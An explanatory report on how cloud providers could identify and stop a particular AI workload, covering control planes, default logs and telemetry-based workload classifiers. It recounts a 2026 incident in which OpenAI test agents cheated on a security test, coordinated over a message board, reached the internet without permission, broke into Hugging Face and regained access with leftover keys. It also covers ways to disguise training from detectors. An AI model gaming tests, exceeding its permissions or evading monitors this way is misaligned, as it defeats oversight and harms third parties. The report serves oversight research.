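# Cloud providers' ability to identify and isolate a specific customer workload

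## How rented AI computing works and who controls each layer

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns large data centres and sells time on the machines inside them, often to customers who never learn where the machines are. AI developers rely heavily on cloud providers because few want to pay up front for a building full of specialised chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins observed in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that much of the training of the most advanced models happened at those three companies, partly through partnerships with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

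This makes the provider one of the few parties that could stop an AI system from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system on a ladder of six rungs. On the second rung, the developer or the cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and revokes the keys and passwords it uses. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. A provider can act on the second rung only if it knows which machines to disconnect.

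Cloud providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is probably enough to recognise some kinds of workload (the programs a customer runs for one purpose) and to add up the computing they use. Determining finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. How much of this a provider can see depends on which parts of the service it runs.

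### From sign-up to a running machine

A company that wants to run a language model on a rented server first opens an account, which the provider uses to bill the customer and grant permissions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a code that it sends to the customer's phone. These steps show that someone can answer that phone and pay with that card, but they do little to establish who that person is unless the provider adds know-your-customer checks like those banks carry out.

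AI models need accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that are built for the models' arithmetic. Providers restrict access to them. Google Cloud, for example, limits the number of GPUs a new project can use, according to its *About GPU instances*. A customer who wants more must request a quota for each chip model in each region, plus a quota for the total. A region is a cluster of connected data centres near a particular city. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that only 101 of the 187 regions run by six large American and Chinese providers offered GPUs in October 2023.

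The company then requests a machine through the control plane, the provider's systems for creating, changing and deleting rented resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists launch steps that include finding a physical server with spare capacity, allocating a network interface, preparing a disk, generating credentials and adding firewall rules. To complete these steps, the provider's systems have to link the account to a server, a disk and a network connection. An investigator would later want to trace those links back to the account.

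A program called the hypervisor divides each physical server into virtual machines. Each virtual machine is called an instance, and several tenants (customers who share the provider's infrastructure) can have instances on the same server. AWS says its hypervisor keeps the instances' processors and memory separate and gives each instance a virtual disk instead of access to the raw device. After an instance stops, the hypervisor also sets its memory to zero before another instance can use it. Anyone who wants the contents of that memory as evidence has to copy them before they are erased.

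For most workloads, Google Cloud passes the whole GPU through to the instance, so the customer's software controls the chip and its memory directly.

Storage comes in two forms. A persistent disk is separate from the instance and can outlive it, while a local disk is in the server itself and loses its data if the instance restarts. Google lets a customer attach one persistent disk, read-only, to several instances at once, so a single stored copy of a model can supply a group of machines.

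Finally, the instance gets a network address and starts work. From then on it no longer needs the control plane, the systems that create and delete resources. AWS chose this design for reliability. AWS's *Static stability* describes the principle that an instance keeps running, and can start again after a reboot, even while the control plane is down. This also makes an AI system harder to stop, because refusing an account's new requests would leave its existing machines running.

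### What the provider runs in four kinds of service

The small company in this example rented a virtual machine. It could have bought more from the provider, or a good deal less.

In a managed model service, such as AWS's Amazon Bedrock, the provider runs the model, and the customer sends in text and gets text back. AWS copies each model developer's software into a separate AWS-run account for that developer in each region. AWS's *Data protection* specifies that the developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' prompts and replies. The company that trained a model therefore can't look up who is using it on Bedrock, so AWS would have to do it.

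Other providers split the work differently. In Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic reportedly runs the Claude models on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. This account comes from *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on a Microsoft forum in which a customer summarises Microsoft's documentation. If the summary is right, Microsoft holds the customer's name and Anthropic holds the customer's prompts.

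With a virtual machine, the provider runs everything up to and including the hypervisor. The customer chooses the operating system, installs the model and holds the passwords. How much the provider can see inside the virtual machine depends partly on how the provider designs its system. AWS points out that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, and gives this as a reason for building a different one. AWS states that on its current servers, no person or system can log in to the host, read an instance's memory or read customer data on encrypted disks, and that staff work through a restricted set of logged commands. This is AWS's description of its own product. Confidential computing goes further by having the hardware keep a workload's memory unreadable to the provider's software, though the provider can still switch off an instance it can't read.

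A bare-metal server comes without the provider's hypervisor, so the provider lacks a convenient way to pause the machine. On AWS, customers can run their own hypervisor or none. Some of the most powerful AI machines come only as bare metal, including Google Cloud's A4X Max series, which uses Nvidia's GB300 chips. The provider may still have other ways to intervene. AWS (2024) describes separate cards that handle system control and disk and network traffic independently of the main board, which holds the processors and memory. AWS should therefore be able to cut off a bare-metal server from the network without help from the software running on it.

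In colocation, the customer owns the machines and rents space, power, cooling and network connections for them. The building's operator can cut the power or unplug a cable, but can do little else. Colgan and colleagues' example of a hard-to-stop system uses leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The underlying model's developer has no operational control over the hardware there. Blocking every network path into a facility means contacting many private firms, and any one of them might be missed.

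Real arrangements are often more complicated than these four. The owner of a private cluster may rent it out to another company, and resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it to their own customers.

### The records that exist by default

An investigation usually begins after the event, so it matters which records exist without anyone having asked for them.

For virtual machines and bare metal, the basic record is a log of requests to the control plane. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account has a 90-day record of these requests, which the customer can't alter. Customers can search only one account and one region at a time, using one filter and a date range, though AWS's own staff may well have better tools. Google similarly always logs administrative actions and system events, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*.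 Except for one data-analysis service, it doesn't log who read or wrote data until the customer enables those logs.

Providers also measure the machines. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists default five-minute readings of processor use, disk activity, network traffic volume and, on some accelerated instances, GPU power draw as a percentage of its maximum. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* describes more detailed readings, such as how busy the GPU's memory is, which require a small program inside the instance. The customer configures that program, so a customer with something to hide can leave it out.

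A managed model service produces more detailed logs. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows a log entry for an ordinary model call, which contains the account number, access key, source network address, model and time. When the model streams its reply, another entry records the amount of text in and out. By default, however, AWS doesn't log calls to the agents that customers build and host on Bedrock.

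Full logging of prompts and replies is off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, customers who turn it on store the logs in their own accounts. AWS keeps its own copies only for certain models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company holds everything customers send to and receive from Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review it, though some customers can get an exemption. For most OpenAI models, AWS does this only for traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. Customers of the same service can therefore leave very different amounts of evidence depending on which model they use.

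| Kind of service | Records that exist by default | Who holds them | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model service (AWS's Bedrock) | Sign-up and billing details; account, key, address, model and time of ordinary model calls; prompts and replies for some models, up to 30 days | The provider; the customer can read the call log | The text, for many models; calls to hosted agents |
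| Virtual machine | Sign-up and billing details; launches, changes and deletions; readings of processor, disk and network volume | The provider; the customer can read the log and the readings | Which programs ran; what was in memory; detailed GPU readings |
| Bare-metal server | Sign-up and billing details; launches, changes and deletions; fewer disk readings than for a virtual machine at AWS | The provider; the customer can read the log and the readings | Everything inside the operating system |
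| Colocation | The contract and the bills for space and power | The building's operator; the customer holds whatever the machines themselves log | Any log of launches or of individual instances |

The colocation row follows from how colocation works. The operator rents out space and power, so it must have a contract and something to bill for, but it has no control plane whose requests it could log. Individual operators may record more.

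### Training, inference and agents

What a provider has to look for depends on whether the customer is making a model or running one.

Training produces a model. Software feeds an enormous amount of text or other data through the model and, step by step, adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request, and it does not change the parameters.

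Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 45 billion times as many arithmetic operations as using it to generate a 1,000-token reply. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters adds about four to the two needed to run the model forwards. Training this model therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, while the reply takes about 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

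At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, which just fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. To finish training within months, a developer needs thousands of chips working on the same model and constantly exchanging results. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technology of the time required those chips to be in the same place.

The gap applies to one running copy. A popular chatbot runs a very large number of copies to serve millions of people, and together they can take up whole data centres. But an AI system that somebody urgently wants to stop may need only one copy to keep going. Colgan and colleagues conclude that far more places can run a finished model than could have trained it, and that those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. A provider that watches only for giant training runs would miss a single running copy.

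Many current AI systems are also agents, which work on a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. A running agent consists of an inference workload and ordinary programs. The programs send the model a description of the situation, receive the next action, carry it out (for example, by running a command or sending an email), save files and repeat the process. They need no accelerator and can run on a cheap virtual machine.

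An agent's programs can run at one provider and call a model at another over the internet. The company hosting the programs then sees a small, unremarkable instance exchanging encrypted traffic with a well-known AI service. The company running the model sees a paying account and a stream of requests from an address that belongs to someone else. If the model's provider cuts off the account, the agent stops, but its programs remain, with their files and passwords, and could call a different model.

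### Four tasks

Stopping an AI system on rented computers therefore requires recognition, attribution, search and control. Recognition means establishing that a given instance, or a given stream of model calls, belongs to that system and not to one of the provider's many innocent customers. Attribution means finding the account behind the workload, since the provider ties both billing details and permissions to the account.

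Next, someone has to find the rest of the workload: other instances in the same account, other accounts with the same operator, and the parts that run at other companies, whose records the provider can't search. Someone also has to cut the workload off by stopping or disconnecting the machines already running, blocking new ones, and revoking the credentials. Colgan and colleagues say revoking credentials might fail because the agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about.

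## What it means to identify a particular AI system

The claim that a cloud provider "can identify" an AI workload may mean that the provider knows the workload is the system being sought (recognition) or knows whose account is behind it (attribution). It may also mean that the provider knows only what kind of work a machine is doing, such as training or running a model (classification).

A provider needs recognition to know what to switch off. Classification and attribution are often easier, and evidence for them is easily mistaken for evidence for recognition.

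Even if a provider's measurements correctly show that a rented GPU server is running a language model, the workload could be a bank's customer-service chatbot or an agent that has escaped from a laboratory.

A provider can also correctly identify the customer behind a workload without learning who is controlling it. In July 2026 an AI agent took over an application that a customer was running on the servers of Modal, a company that rents out computing for AI, and used it to attack someone else. According to Modal, the customer had left the application open to the internet without a password and had designed it to run code that anyone submitted. Identifying the customer would have led Modal to someone who had no part in the attack.

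A provider can recognize a particular system without knowing who the customer is or what the machine is running. If a victim reports the network address an attack came from and the exact time, the provider may be able to find the instance that was using the address. It then knows which machine to disconnect, even if the customer signed up with a stolen card.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agent on Modal's servers was one of several hundred OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they looked for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

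OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the company had warnings well before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

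On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal software repository. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered that agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

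The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet | OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July |
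| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder early in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who ran them |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion affected its data | Neither company made the connection |
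| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs | OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving inside its own network, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face | Both companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

The link emerged almost by accident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at a security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI specifies in its report that this was true of two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's software repository and an account at another company that the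 agents had used for storage. OpenAI had found the same account in its own investigation.

From 16 to 20 July, then, OpenAI had attribution and classification for the workload that Hugging Face was trying to explain. The agents were OpenAI's own and were taking a test OpenAI had set, but it didn't recognise them as the intruder.

Hugging Face, by contrast, could pick out the intruder's actions on its own systems, and reconstructed more than 17,000 of them, but it didn't know which AI system was responsible. It guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without any, and both guesses were wrong. A search of every AI company's paying customers would have missed the main model, because OpenAI had no customers for it.

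The response to the 27 June alert failed in a different way. OpenAI's responders knew what the workload was, whose it was and that it was the source of the scanning, so better identification would not have helped that day. They misjudged how serious it was, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

This is unlikely to be an isolated incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing.

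### What counts as the same system

The incident also shows that it can be hard to define what a provider should look for. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A search for the original model would have missed these agents, even though they were continuing the same break-in.

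A search for the model can also be incomplete. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July. On 29 July they found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own model, so an outside provider that knows less about the model should expect to do worse.

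So a request to "find the system" has to specify what to find. It could mean every copy of a model, every agent working towards a particular goal, or every machine that holds the stolen keys. These overlap, but each requires a different search.

### Why a provider usually needs an identifier

An identifier is a checkable detail that points to a workload, such as a network address with a time, an account number, an access key or a file hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents). The argument that providers depend on identifiers goes like this:

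1. A provider hosts very many workloads that look alike from outside.
2. It normally can't see what is inside them.
3. Therefore it can find one particular system only if someone gives it an identifier, or if the system behaves distinctively.

The first premise is weakest for the largest training runs, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once. It is much stronger for a finished model, which may need only a couple of GPUs. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 100,000 servers running language models, and one of them runs the system being sought. A test that identifies the right server 99 per cent of the time, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, would flag about 1,000 wrong servers. Any given flagged server would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being the right one. An address and a time could instead lead directly to the right machine.

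OpenAI's agents are a real example of the same difficulty. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents, all of which had the same owner and were taking the same test. They differed from the rest mainly in what they did, so someone looking for them would have had to look at behaviour.

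The second premise holds for a virtual machine on AWS, if AWS is right that its staff can't read the machine's memory. It is less true of a managed model service, where the text passes through the provider's systems and, for some models, is stored there for up to 30 days.

But having the text doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it in time. OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning, in which one of them described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but nobody acted on it. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of this reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may well be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for and had used the incident to improve its monitors.

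Automatic checks can also misclassify text they can read. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The text did contain attack commands, but the customer submitting it was the victim. Hugging Face had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers.

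### When the provider knows which model is running

A managed model service looks like the best counterexample to the argument, because the provider knows which model each customer is calling. This helps less when more customers use the model. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind most of the intrusion, so knowing its name would have narrowed the search a great deal. Knowing the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have helped far less, because that model is on general sale.

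The provider of a popular model therefore still needs an identifier to search for, which could be the text the model wrote. A victim who has saved an intruder's exact commands could send them to the provider, which could look for them in the replies it has kept. This wouldn't work if the provider hadn't kept the replies, or if the agent's other programs had changed the text before using it. The victim would also have to guess which provider to ask, and Hugging Face didn't know whether the intruder was using a hosted model at all.

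### Finding a system by its behaviour

The argument's conclusion allows for a system that reveals itself. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI about what that might look like, and published their findings in *Signals in the Noise* about two weeks before the break-in. Of the behavioural signs, the interviewees considered two the most useful to act on: an AI system doing far more than its task requires, and great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial goal.

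OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws and broke into another company in order to cheat on a test. To notice the mismatch between that behaviour and its goal, an observer has to know both. OpenAI knew the goal, but Hugging Face saw only the behaviour. Modal was hosting an application designed to run strangers' code, so unfamiliar code was normal there.

The interviewees had the most confidence in watching network traffic to the companies that run the most capable models. An agent has to contact its model at every step, so Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to detect an AI system out of control. The method would probably have failed in July, because the agents were using OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI's research environment, where calls to those models would have looked normal. It seems better suited to an agent that has left its developer's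 systems and rents access to a model like any other customer.

The incident also supports their point that many of the most revealing traces are in private records, held by cloud and model providers rather than by the organisations now watching for AI risks.

Every alert in this case came from unusual behaviour, which led OpenAI to investigate on 27 June and 19 July and Hugging Face to detect the intruder. But each company could tell from its alerts only that something was wrong on its own systems. The companies needed credentials, a hostname and an account name to establish that they were investigating the same thing. So the argument's conclusion should probably be narrower. Distinctive behaviour can lead a provider to a suspicious workload, but a provider looking for a system that did something elsewhere also needs a detail that connects the two places.

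### Which identifier would have shortened the delay

The most useful identifier was probably the hostname of OpenAI's software repository, because OpenAI's staff could have recognised it as their own without searching any logs. Hugging Face was the obvious party to supply it, and the obvious time was 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch, assuming Hugging Face had found the hostname by then. OpenAI's report shows only that Hugging Face had it on 20 July.

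Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its analysis had extracted indicators, meaning details that others could use to search for the same intruder, but its post didn't list any. A victim can reasonably withhold these details, because publishing them might warn the attacker or expose passwords or keys that still work. The victim can still give a hostname privately to a company that gets in touch.

OpenAI might also have found the answer on its own. On 10 July, one of its agents had posted 14 Hugging Face credentials to the agents' message board, all belonging to other people. Although AI companies routinely exchange traffic with Hugging Face, they don't routinely handle other people's credentials, so a search for these on 17 July would have given OpenAI good reason to suspect its own agents. But OpenAI was trying to find out whether it was a victim, so it had little reason to search its own experiments.

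Modal was the least able to start the process. It knew its customer, but to find the intruder it would have needed Hugging Face or OpenAI to tell it which application to examine and when. It could then have looked for the address the agent was connecting from. Modal's note on the incident doesn't give the date it learned of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed on 28 July that the agent had used the application. The agent had first run code there 19 days earlier.

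On the same day, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and that it was still notifying service owners. The companies hosting parts of the attack may therefore have learned about it from the developer, although one might have hoped they would warn the developer.

A match on 17 July would have saved three days. It would have come too late for Hugging Face, where the compromise had ended on 13 July, but it might have spared OpenAI some damage. On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, which they probably could not have done if OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym runs on 17 July. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to act on the warnings it received before 11 July, which it could have done without an outside identifier.

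Even the match on 20 July depended on unusually favourable conditions. The agents' developer was also their operator, it had kept detailed records, and it contacted the victim voluntarily. If the operator had wanted to stay hidden, Hugging Face would have had to start from an address or an account name and ask one provider after another to check its records.

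## What hardware and network measurements reveal about a workload

A provider that has no address or account name to search for can still examine its own telemetry, such as measurements of power draw, memory use and traffic volume. These measurements show how hard a customer's machines are working and how that changes over time, without revealing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers use telemetry to check what AI developers do with rented computers. Several groups have since tested the idea with impressive results, but most of the tests involve classifying workloads by type rather than recognizing one particular system.

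### What a provider can measure without reading content

Heim and colleagues compiled a list of such measurements from privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. The table shows which ones providers already collected in 2024.

| Level | Examples | Did providers collect it routinely? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips; hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
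| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power draw; traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some providers did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable, since providers normally can't inspect it |

Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job. A provider that has found one machine belonging to a system could therefore follow this traffic to the others on its own network, even if it can't tell what the machines are doing.

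Routine readings are often too infrequent for the methods described below. AWS's default readings come every five minutes, whereas the main experiments used at least one reading a second. A provider taking readings every five minutes would have to collect at least 300 times as many to copy those experiments.

### Estimating how much computing a customer used

The simplest estimate needs only the billing records and one assumption:

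operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A provider can assume a typical value or measure how busy the chips were.

A 2023 US government order, since withdrawn, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. At that utilisation, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so around 38,000 would be enough. Very few customers rent even the smaller number, and a provider could list them from its invoices.

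This method can't find a single running copy of a model, because a customer running one would use too little compute to stand out from ordinary customers. By the same calculation, two H100s at the same utilisation for the same 90 days would perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one 19,000th of the reporting threshold.

Billing records also give only an upper limit on what a customer did with the chips. The customer may have used them for one large training run, for several small ones, or to serve a finished model to the public. To tell these uses apart, the provider has to look at the chips' activity.

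### Why training leaves a mark

Training takes about three times as many operations as inference for the same amount of text, so it uses roughly three times as much energy. A developer can spread out or reduce this extra work, but can't train a model without it.

When many chips train one AI model together, they have to stop and exchange results before starting the next step. Their power draw rises while they compute and falls while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In its model, the cycle repeats about once a second, the chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and their power draw drops by around 30 per cent while they communicate.

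Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded this kind of pattern on real hardware at a US national laboratory. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, training an existing model further on new data. They used between 2 and 16 machines with four H100 GPUs each and took ten power readings a second. After about three minutes of loading, the power began to swing as computing alternated with communication and data transfers, and the swings became more pronounced as they added machines. Each GPU drew about 73 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test, so power can vary widely.

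Inference usually lacks this regular pattern because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones. Power use still rises and falls, but without a single dominant frequency.

### Classifying work from readings of the chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying a chip's activity from measures such as power was "likely difficult" if a well-resourced government was trying to deceive the observer. The 2026 experiments give more reason for optimism, although the people disguising workloads in them had fewer resources than a government.

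*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the most powerful data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's GPUs, which measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the machine.

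Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. It also transferred well to new hardware, with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy on undisguised work when tested on a GPU model left out of the classifier's training data.

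In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to make training look like something else. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every type of disguise once it had trained on examples, but types missing from its training data were harder to catch. In the last round, when the disguises drew on knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, the detection rate for unfamiliar types fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

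That range is probably pessimistic for a cloud provider, because it assumes customers know how the classifier works, and a provider has no reason to show them. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. They also found that disguised workloads were much easier to catch when spread over several GPUs, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent. Large training runs need many GPUs, so the weakest results apply to the smallest runs.

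A bigger problem for providers may be getting readings they can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the hypervisor or the hardware. But providers often hand a whole GPU over to the customer's virtual machine. Software inside that machine can then read the counters, while the provider may need the customer's cooperation to read them. A customer with something to hide could refuse or send false values. AWS reports GPU power draw by default for some machines, so providers may be able to get at least one of the nine readings another way.

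Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU instead of using the counters. The probe took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computation with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. They also tested the classifier on each of four disguises after training it on the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added a special rule that raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

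A provider owns its machines, so it could fit such probes without asking anyone, but it would need one for each GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp have shown only that the method works on one GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues, 2026) covers a more extreme case, where neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy. It uses timing and memory behaviour to estimate whether a GPU is really in use. That problem matters more to an outside inspector than to a provider checking customers on its own hardware.

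### Detecting training from a building's power meter

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could reveal training. Such a meter would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip and would work without relying on software on the machines. However, their evidence is weaker than that from the chip experiments because they used simulated power data.

The method relies on the once-a-second cycle of computing and communicating. In a real training run, the length of that cycle varies, because an overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours. In the simulations, a simple test that looked for a strong signal at one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

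The researchers therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. They split each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured the strength of each frequency in each piece. Then they searched for the best path of frequencies across the pieces, rewarding a strong signal and penalising sudden jumps in frequency. A drifting training rhythm forms a strong, smooth path, which random fluctuations rarely do.

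This caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute recording. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. AWS's five-minute readings would be too infrequent to show the rhythm.

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day and set a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 innocent runs.

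The researchers needed the day-long test to detect the most effective disguise. Seven of the eight types they tried hid at most about a quarter of the five-minute periods. The strongest version of the eighth hid 73 per cent, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In an experiment with a small language model, training the model equally well took 93 per cent more computing with that version and 267 per cent more with another version of the same disguise. The researchers don't know whether the increase would be as large for the biggest models.

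A building's power meter measures all customers at once, which is the greatest difficulty for a cloud provider. In the simulations, one job used 90 per cent of the power that went to AI work. That might be realistic for a building rented to a single developer, but in a building shared by hundreds of customers, many rhythms would be mixed together, and the provider couldn't tell from the meter whose they were. A provider could instead meter the racks it has assigned to one account, which would tie any alarm to a customer. How well the method would work on those racks is an open question.

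The meter also responds to any regular cycle, whether or not training causes it. Large batches of inference could produce one, and so can the power controls built into GPUs. An alarm is therefore a reason to check what a customer is doing, but it is far from proof of training.

### Why most alarms could be false

When a provider looks for a few training runs among many jobs, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones, just as they can when it looks for one server among 100,000. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9 per cent of training (its recall) and wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of other work (its false-positive rate). It would correctly flag about 10 jobs (10 × 0.989) and wrongly flag about 306 (9,990 × 0.0306), so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct.

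More than 97 per cent of alarms were genuine in the researchers' data, where most runs were training. The classifier here is the same, but only one job in a thousand is training.

The table shows two ways to reduce false positives. The second row assumes, for illustration, that only 50 of the 10,000 jobs use more than 1,000 chips and that all 10 training runs are among them. The third row assumes that the provider could cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent without missing more training runs.

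| Approach | Jobs tested | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every job | 10,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| Test only jobs with more than 1,000 chips | 50 | 10 | 1 | 89% |
| Test every job with a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Filtering by chip count first makes the biggest difference, and the provider can do this from its billing records. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for the same reason. They also suggest asking large customers to declare their workloads, so that the provider only has to investigate when the measurements disagree with the declaration. They think even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

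The third row is harder to achieve. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the classifier flags a job, but it will then miss more training. Watching each job for longer should also help, since the published error rates apply to 30-second stretches and a job may run for days. This works well if the errors are random, but badly if a job that isn't training consistently resembles it.

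Filtering by size would also discard a finished model running on two GPUs, along with thousands of harmless jobs of the same size.

### Telling one inference workload from another

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would label both an escaped AI agent and a bank's chatbot as inference. For this reason, Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers couldn't act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

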